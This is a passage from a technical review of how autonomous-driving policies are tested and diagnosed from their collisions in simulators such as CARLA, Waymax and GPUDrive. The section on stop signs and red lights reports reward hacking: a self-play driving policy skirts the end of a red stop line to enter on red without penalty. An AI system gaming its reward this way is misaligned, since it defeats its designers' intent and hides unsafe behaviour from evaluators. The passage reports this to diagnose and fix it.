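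*NeuroNCAP* (2024) builds a closed-loop simulator from real images by training a neural network on a recorded nuScenes drive. As the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, the network renders what its cameras would see. The hazards, modelled on the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, are a stationary obstacle in the lane, an oncoming vehicle, and a vehicle crossing from the side. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which uses the simulator to test a driving model, describes two measures, a collision rate and a score that also gives credit for a slower impact. Planners that did well in ordinary open-loop tests had serious failures in these scenarios.

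Such a simulator reconstructs every image, so a policy may respond to rendering flaws as well as to the hazard. ReactBench-AD keeps the original pixels but cannot simulate the vehicle driving on. An evaluator with both could use the edited pairs to test whether the policy responds to the object, and the closed-loop runs to check whether the response is enough.

### Collisions missing from world models

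A driving world model is a network that generates video of what will happen next, given a camera image and a path for the ego vehicle. It could in principle replace a hand-built simulator, but only if it can show collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether models can do this, using dashcam footage of 100 real collisions. Each model received one frame from shortly before the collision and the path the car actually took. The researchers then watched the generated videos to measure collision recall, the share of videos that contain a collision.

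Two established models, Vista and GEM, had recall of 9% and 12% half a second before impact. Most often, the generated car left its assigned path, for example by stopping. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle never closed, or the other vehicle swerved away or vanished. The paper attributes this to training data in which dangerous moments almost always end safely.

The researchers trained their own model on routine driving and accident videos, and its recall was 86%. Part of its lead may be due to the test footage, which came from the same collection as its accident training videos, though the clips were different. The model also showed false collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful dashcam clips and in at most 1% of 100 nuScenes clips.

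Even 1% is far too high for estimating a collision rate, because real crashes are much rarer than one clip in 100. The model is more useful for comparing two paths from the same moment. In six trials, the researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a real van and used the generated videos to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy started crossing, their model led to braking at all 30 decision points, compared with 30% for Vista. Before the crossing, their model led to unnecessary braking at three of 30 points, each time just before the dummy moved. Anyone who uses a world model to test a policy should first measure the model's collision recall, because a simulator that seldom shows crashes can make unsafe policies look safe.

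### The seconds before a generated crash

Programs that generate crashes on purpose often make the other vehicle accelerate into the collision, whereas real drivers usually brake or swerve when they notice the danger. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides a crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding.

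The CrashSim generator starts from a nuScenes scene. A model that reads images and text picks a vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the ego vehicle. CrashSim then retrieves a similar case from a small library of reconstructed real crashes and uses its timing and relative motion to steer a traffic generator. The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when the researchers removed the library. The library therefore makes the generated crashes more realistic, but the emergency response still takes up too little of the sequence. This shortfall affects judgements of fault and avoidability, because a driver who brakes late gives the ego vehicle more room than one who accelerates.

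CrashSim is also meant to reproduce the mix of crash types in US crash statistics. The total variation distance between its mix and the US mix, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they have nothing in common, was 0.093, compared with 0.281 without the model that interprets the scene. Lane-change crashes remain too common because nuScenes has many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it in closed loop. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planners was 0.08 in ordinary nuScenes scenes and 0.58 in nuCrash. CrashSim generates movements but not camera images, so it cannot test policies like those in ReactBench-AD.

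Tests that place a hazard in the vehicle's path don't measure how often crashes happen, even when the mix of crash types is realistic. ReactBench-AD inserts a pedestrian where the recorded driver had a clear road, so the vehicle appears to have driven towards someone in plain view. A cautious policy might have slowed down earlier and never reached that state. The 62% rate of unsafe plans applies only to a vehicle already in that state, and only records of ordinary driving by the same policy could show how often it gets there.

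## Reading failure modes of learned policies from their collisions

A crash count measures how often a policy fails, but an engineer repairing the policy needs to know how it fails. A failure mode combines a situation with an action, such as moving back into the lane too early after passing a parked van. Researchers usually find failure modes by watching recordings of crashes. They have described many failure modes in detail but have tested far fewer of the causes they propose.

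### From a crash list to a cause

The work takes five steps.

1. Label every crash with the parts of the two road users that touched, the angle between them, both speeds, and who was moving. Add what each of them did in the last five seconds or so, and whether the ego vehicle had already crashed earlier in the run.
2. Group crashes with similar labels.
3. Watch a random sample from each group. The most spectacular crashes may not be typical.
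4. Write down a possible cause in a form that predicts what would happen if one thing were different.
5. Change only that thing and run the same scenes again with the same seeds.

Different mistakes can produce the same impact, and only the vehicles' movements in the seconds before contact show which vehicle caused it. For example, the ego vehicle might pass a parked van, move back too early and scrape its right side against the van's front corner. In another run, the van might pull out while the ego vehicle is alongside, and the same two parts might touch at a similar angle and speed.

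The engineer might suspect that the policy moves back early because a car is close behind, and could test this by deleting that car and rerunning the scenes. If the crashes continue, the car behind was not the cause, but if most of them disappear, it probably was. Deleting any car can disturb a policy, so it is useful to also delete a distant car that should not matter, as a control.

The fault may also lie outside the policy, and each possibility has its own check:

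- If the simulator is at fault, for example because it placed two vehicles on the same spot, a different driver will usually crash there too.
- If the model that drives the other vehicles is at fault, the crash should disappear under a more realistic traffic model.
- If the measure is at fault, a corrected scoring rule will give a different verdict on the same recording.

### Sorting collisions into 968 types

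Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, automate the grouping. They classify each collision by three properties:

| Property | Categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Point of impact | Left, centre or right of the front or back, and the left or right side | 8 |
| Relative speed | Ten bands from 0 to 100 km/h, and one for anything faster | 11 |
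| Relative angle | Ten bands from 0° to 180°, and one for the remaining cases | 11 |

This gives 8 × 11 × 11 = 968 possible types. The researchers used these types to evaluate EVITA, a search program that creates traffic in which the system under test drives every vehicle. In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving system on a city map, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest, an earlier program, found 30 collisions of 4 types.

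List length does not explain this difference, although longer crash lists tend to contain more types. A random sample of 30 of EVITA's 53 collisions would cover at least eight of the 14 types on average, however unevenly the collisions were spread across them.

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions between vehicles lead to more varied collisions. Their results on five highway and suburban maps fit this, but their results with Apollo do not. With Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but far fewer types of collision.

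Many of the 968 types hardly ever occur, so finding only 14 does not mean that nearly all failure modes remain undiscovered. The collisions in this study clustered at relative speeds of about 10 and 20 km/h and at angles of about 20°, which the researchers link to failed overtaking. The boundaries between types are also arbitrary. If the angle bands are equally wide, one ends at 18°, so impacts at 17° and 19° count as different types. The two crashes with the parked van could count as the same type despite their different causes. An engineer can use the types to choose which recordings to watch, but still has to watch them to find out what caused each collision.

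### Separating moving, standing and rear-end cases

Separating collisions by how they happened can change how we interpret a crash count. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) adds a selection module to an imitation-trained planner. The planner proposes several paths, and the module replaces the planner's first choice if the vehicle's own sensors or roadside sensors indicate a likely collision. In 85 test drives in CARLA, the combined system had 31 collisions with other road users. In 19 of these collisions, the other road user ran into the ego vehicle from behind or hit it while it was stationary.

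The 31 collisions amount to more than one for every three drives, but this rate probably overstates how often the module misses hazards or reacts too late. Only 12 collisions, or one for every seven drives, happened while the ego vehicle was moving and did not involve a hit from behind. Earlier braking could prevent some of those 12, but it would do little about the other 19 and might add to them.

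The 19 also include both moving and stationary vehicles hit from behind. A moving vehicle may have braked abruptly, while a stationary one may have stopped in a bad place or just joined a queue. Queues are plausible here because 13 of the system's 17 blocked drives ended behind stationary traffic. To compare the system with another, an evaluator would have to split the other system's collisions the same way.

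Li and colleagues give a finer breakdown for 72 short scenes that they designed to be difficult. In 40 of these, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle, and the system collided in 11. The time available made a large difference:

| Time from first sight to the pedestrian entering the lane | Scenes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 18 | 9 |
| 1.8 to 2.7 s | 22 | 2 |

Stopping from the approach speed of 5 m/s takes about 1.1 seconds, including 0.3 seconds to react, so most of the collisions happened where there was barely time to stop.

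Across all 72 scenes, the system had 13 collisions with pedestrians. In nine, the pedestrian collided with the right side of the moving vehicle. In the other four, the vehicle had braked to below 0.5 m/s before its front touched the pedestrian. The pedestrians followed a script and could not react, whereas a real person might have stopped in some of these cases. The count therefore depends partly on how the pedestrians were modeled, although the vehicle still drove across their paths.

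In 14 of the 17 collisions of all kinds, the module had rated the planner's choice as too risky within the last three seconds before impact. The failure was more often in the response than in the detection, as with the vision-language models that described a pedestrian but did not brake enough.

### Editing the inputs of an imitation-trained planner

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for the causes of a planner's failures by editing its input. Their planner imitates PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for CARLA. It receives object positions instead of images, so the researchers could move a car or remove a traffic cone by changing a few numbers. The planner completed 83.8% of the routes in Bench2Drive without a failure, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite. Many of the planner's failures happened when it had to steer around an obstacle.

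The edits produced some revealing mistakes:

| Change to the scene | Planner's response |
|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane, or to the right of the ego vehicle's lane | Steered as if they blocked its own lane |
| Cones removed but the warning sign left in the lane | Did not steer around the sign |
| Ego vehicle moved closer to the roadworks | Planned a lane change too gradual to clear them |
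| Ego vehicle turned by 10° to 15° while traffic was oncoming | Raised its planned speed abruptly |
| Ego vehicle moved to within 6 metres of a parked car about to pull out | Planned to drive at 36 km/h |
| Speed limit raised from 50 to 120 km/h at a pedestrian crossing | Planned to stop closer to the pedestrian |

The planner reacted to the cones as a signal for a familiar manoeuvre and planned that manoeuvre even where it did not fit. These results show that it had not learned a general rule for avoiding objects.

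The turned vehicle is the clearest example of a shortcut, which is a pattern that works in the training data but has no sound connection to the task. PDM-Lite starts to pull out only when the road is clear, so a vehicle at an angle beside an obstacle in the training data could nearly always proceed. The planner apparently learned to treat the vehicle's angle as a sign that the road was clear. In all four scenes the researchers tested, turning the vehicle led the planner to plan a move into oncoming traffic.

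The edits show that the planner's output depends on the cones, the angle and the speed limit, but not why. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a lack of variety in the obstacles and in PDM-Lite's driving. They found that the lane changes in the data had very similar shapes, which makes their explanation more plausible, but they did not retrain the planner on more varied drives. A direct test of their explanation for the shortcut would be to add training drives in which PDM-Lite starts to pull out and then waits for a car to pass.

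The researchers did test one large change to the training data, by removing every drive from the simulated town that contains the validation routes. A driving score adjusted for long routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The town had supplied almost 40% of the data, and they filled the gap with repeated samples from other towns. The drop could therefore come from the unfamiliar town, less varied training data, or both.

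Some collisions could instead be diagnosed by elimination. The planner sometimes returned to its lane too early and scraped the obstacle. The planned path was probably at fault, because the planner uses the same steering and speed controller as PDM-Lite, which does not have this problem. PDM-Lite passes obstacles very closely, so a planner that imitates it has little room for error. Larger margins in the training drives might help, but this is also untested.

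In other collisions, the planner lacked information. On some rural roads, oncoming vehicles cut slightly into its lane while a fence on the right limits how far it can move over. PDM-Lite takes the fence into account, but the planner repeatedly hit fences because its input does not include them. More practice with the same inputs probably would not solve this.

The failure with the parked car that pulls out involves both the policy and the simulator. CARLA starts the parked car according to the ego vehicle's speed. The planner had learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and braked before anything moved, which delayed the car's start. The car then cut in late, a situation absent from the training data, and the planner accelerated. A real driver would not wait for a trigger based on another car's speed. Running the scene with the parked car on a fixed timer would show how much of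 the problem depends on CARLA.

The study does not report how many crashes each mechanism caused, so an engineer would know several things to repair but not which repair would prevent the most collisions.

### Driving on after a crash

The planner's training data also contained no examples of what to do after a crash. It included only successful drives, and Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the few samples in which another vehicle had hit a stationary ego vehicle. In many test runs, the planner kept accelerating after a collision and often hit something else.

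If a vehicle hits a parked car, keeps going and hits two more, the crash list contains three collisions, but only the first began in normal driving. An evaluator should keep all three, because the later impacts can also hurt people, but should look for the original mistake only in the first.

CARLA's scoring makes the right response less obvious. A vehicle that forces its way out can resume its route and may gain more points than it loses in further collision penalties. One that waits may receive a smaller penalty when the scenario times out and the other vehicles disappear, but CARLA may also end the route because the vehicle is blocked. The planner never trained on the score, so it did not learn this trade-off. The missing examples are a more likely explanation, although nobody has tested whether adding some would make the planner stop.

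### Fifteen collisions of a self-play policy

Self-play policies do encounter collisions during training, so they should have different weaknesses. Sisask and colleagues reviewed every collision that the better of their two Tartu policies had with another vehicle in three CARLA benchmarks. The last column below is an interpretation of their descriptions:

| What happened | Collisions | Likely source |
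|---|---|---|
| The vehicles scraped each other's sides | 5 | Policy, unless the other vehicle moved over |
| The ego vehicle was passing in the oncoming lane | 3 | Policy |
| The ego vehicle did not yield at a four-way stop | 2 | Policy |
| A simulated vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind | 3 | Traffic model, or sudden braking by the policy |
| A simulated vehicle drove head-on into the ego vehicle on the wrong side of the road | 1 | Traffic model |
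| The run began with the vehicles already in contact | 1 | Simulator |

About ten of the 15 collisions therefore look like errors by the policy. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that share is 38% to 88%, and the ranking of the causes could easily change with another set of routes.

The policy failed in a different mix of ways in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic. In 32% of the 56 failures the researchers examined, the ego vehicle either drove too close to the edge of the road or turned away so sharply that its rear swung into the edge. In another 14%, it hit a vehicle that had braked ahead or come from the side, and in 13% it left too little room when passing. A further 20% happened because another vehicle appeared in front of the ego vehicle or inside it, and no change to the policy could prevent the collisions in which the other vehicle appeared inside.

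Some collisions are also artifacts of the measurement. In this benchmark, the collision rate is 0.61% for the recorded human drives, 2.20% for the Tartu policy, and 0.43% for Gigaflow, which inspired the Tartu study. The Tartu policy has room to improve, but a difference between two policies that both score below 0.61% might reflect faulty bounding boxes or starting positions.

In self-play, a crash also depends heavily on the other driver. Vehicles with a randomly drawn collision-penalty weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions late in the Tartu training, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The weight of the other vehicle in these collisions made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a careful driver can do only so much to avoid a careless one. A list of training crashes should therefore record both drivers' penalty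 weights, or an engineer may blame the policy for behaviour that the reward was designed to allow.

### Stop signs, red lights and the reward

The Tartu policies broke traffic rules far more often than they hit other vehicles. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations and sorted them as follows:

| What the policy did | Share |
|---|---|
| Drove through when no other vehicle required it to yield | 62% |
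| Stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| Failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

The split suggests that the policy usually yields when it needs to, but responds to other vehicles rather than to the sign. Counting all 117 equally as failures to stop obscures this pattern.

Sisask and colleagues tested how stop lines affect yielding in 63 scenes on their Tartu map. In each scene, two vehicles approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line. No vehicles collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenes, the yielding changed in only one. This is good evidence that the stop line has almost no influence on who goes first.

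The researchers suspect that the violations occur because they included no penalty for crossing a stop line. They left it out because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. They did not train a policy with the penalty, and they have not found a general way for a program to judge whether a vehicle yielded.

Most of the 110 red-light violations inspected were counted because training and CARLA define a violation differently. Rescoring the recordings under the training definition would check that estimate without new driving. In the remaining 16%, the policy exploited a gap in the reward. The training simulator draws a red stop line only across the lane that enters the junction, so the vehicle moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered on red without a penalty.

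This is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The highway agent that accepted more crashes for a speed bonus followed its reward in a similar way. The recordings and the shape of the stop line make the explanation convincing, but the researchers have not yet tested their proposed fix, a penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red.

Collision counts would also miss much of the policy's behaviour towards pedestrians. For example, a vehicle can avoid a collision by passing behind a pedestrian, which few pedestrians would consider giving way. In 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, the vehicle stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian walked across, the vehicle stopped in only 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%.

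### The gap to Gigaflow

Rule violations also explain most of the large difference in driving scores between the Tartu policy and Gigaflow. The table gives each rate for the Tartu policy first and for Gigaflow second:

| CARLA benchmark | Vehicle collisions | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 0.02 / 0.07 | 2.20 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.00 |
| LAV | 0.04 / 0.00 | 3.66 / 0.00 | 2.13 / 0.00 |
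| Longest6 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 2.82 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.03 |

If 84% of the red-light violations on LAV came from the different definitions, removing those violations would still leave a rate of about 0.6, far above Gigaflow's. The different definitions therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

Gigaflow's results also cast doubt on the suggested causes. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow's rewards for traffic lights were very similar to theirs. They believe it also had no stop-line penalty, although its published description is contradictory. If they are right, a missing or badly drawn stop line cannot be the full explanation, because Gigaflow learned to obey these rules anyway.

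Model size and training maps might also matter. Gigaflow has about six million parameters, ten times as many as the Tartu policies, and it trained on CARLA's own maps. The Tartu researchers suspect that their policies got stuck in tight turns because the roads were unfamiliar. They also recommend larger models, although size made little difference in their early trials. A fair test would vary one of these factors at a time.

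They report one comparison that isolates a cause of failure. During training, they randomly varied how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration commands, without telling the policy. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress, so the variation was essential for moving these policies to a simulator with different vehicle dynamics.

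Gigaflow's crash rate also seems to depend on the other drivers. Among copies of itself, it reportedly drove more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents. If the CARLA rates are per kilometre, as is usual, it had one vehicle collision about every 12 kilometres on Longest6. The maps and conditions also differed between the two tests, but Gigaflow's copies drive the way it does, unlike CARLA's vehicles.

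### Rare road layouts and a time limit

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a small self-play policy in GPUDrive, another simulator based on recorded traffic. In 10,000 new scenes, an average of 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. About 9% of the scenes contained at least one failure, a higher rate because each scene has many vehicles that could fail.

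To find the remaining failure modes, the researchers examined the worst 0.5% of scenes for each kind of failure, or about 50 scenes each. Three patterns stood out:

- Unusual layouts, such as roundabouts, tight corners and car parks, caused trouble, especially for large vehicles.
- Collisions were common at junctions, on fast highways and in crowds, where one driver has to make room for another.
- Vehicles with distant destinations tried to squeeze through narrow gaps to arrive before the time limit of about nine seconds.

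Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates, which is only seven or eight scenes. Whether that share is high depends on how common roundabouts are in the whole test set. If they appear in 1% of all scenes, they are a serious weakness of the policy, but if they appear in 10%, the excess is small.

The rushed driving may come from the task's time limit more than from any general weakness in the policy. One could test this by training the policy with a longer limit and checking whether the squeezing stops.

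The researchers also found almost no correlation (0.01) between collisions and leaving the road in the unsolved scenes, and concluded that the two kinds of failure were unrelated. Selecting only unsolved scenes weakens this conclusion. An unsolved scene without a collision must contain some other failure, such as a vehicle leaving the road, which pushes the correlation down and can hide a positive relationship across all 10,000 scenes.

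The researchers' best causal evidence comes from an experiment on destinations behind the vehicle. Fewer than 2% of the vehicles in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn. The researchers took 13 test scenes that the policy solved perfectly and moved the destinations behind the vehicles. The share of vehicles that arrived fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. Nothing else had changed, so the new destinations must have caused the drop.

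After 15 minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes, every vehicle arrived. This quick improvement supports the idea that the policy had lacked practice. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same scenes, so the policy may have learned those particular turns without learning to turn around in general.

### Approaching a braking car

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) compared imitation and self-play using the same kind of camera-based network, DrivoR. They trained one version to copy human drives (behaviour cloning). The second version drove every vehicle in a simplified simulator, while a separate self-play policy that knew every vehicle's exact position showed it the right path from each situation. The researchers then adapted the second version's image processing to real camera images.

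In one example, both versions approach a car that is slowing to a stop. The imitation-trained version keeps its speed, plans a path straight ahead and runs into the car. The self-play version slows down, waits until the car has stopped, then steers around it. Rowe and colleagues say that the moments before such a stop are too rare in human recordings for the imitation-trained version to learn from them.

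One pair of recordings cannot establish this, but they also compared training methods more broadly. They trained the same simpler version of DrivoR in three ways, adapted each to real images and tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real driving footage:

| Training method | Average driving score |
|---|---|
| Copying recorded drives | 18.6 |
| Correction from the teacher while driving one vehicle | 30.1 |
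| Correction from the teacher while driving every vehicle | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the network drive and correcting it in the situations it reached. Self-play, in which the network drives all the vehicles, added only 3.1 points. This supports the general claim that imitation leaves a policy unprepared for situations outside normal human driving, but self-play contributed less than the single example suggests. The score combines several kinds of failure, so it does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding stopped cars. Starting each version at several distances behind a braking car would show this.

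Across the whole HUGSIM test, the full imitation-trained version of DrivoR collided at an average of 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play version. Self-play does not always make crashes gentler. In the earlier delta-v comparison, the plain self-play policy had harder crashes than its counterpart with human data. The teacher's rewards and the situations in the HUGSIM test may both have contributed to the difference here.

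The imitation-trained version nevertheless did better in the most extreme scenes, scoring 32.5 points against the self-play version's 21.6. After watching recordings, Rowe and colleagues concluded that it drove fast enough to escape vehicles that were trying to hit it, while the self-play version gave way and got stuck. The collision speeds fit this explanation, but they come from all the scenes, not just the extreme ones, and only from runs that ended in a crash. Limiting the imitation-trained version's speed in the extreme scenes would test the explanation directly. If the version's lead disappeared, speed would explain the higher score, rather than better judgement about the other vehicles.
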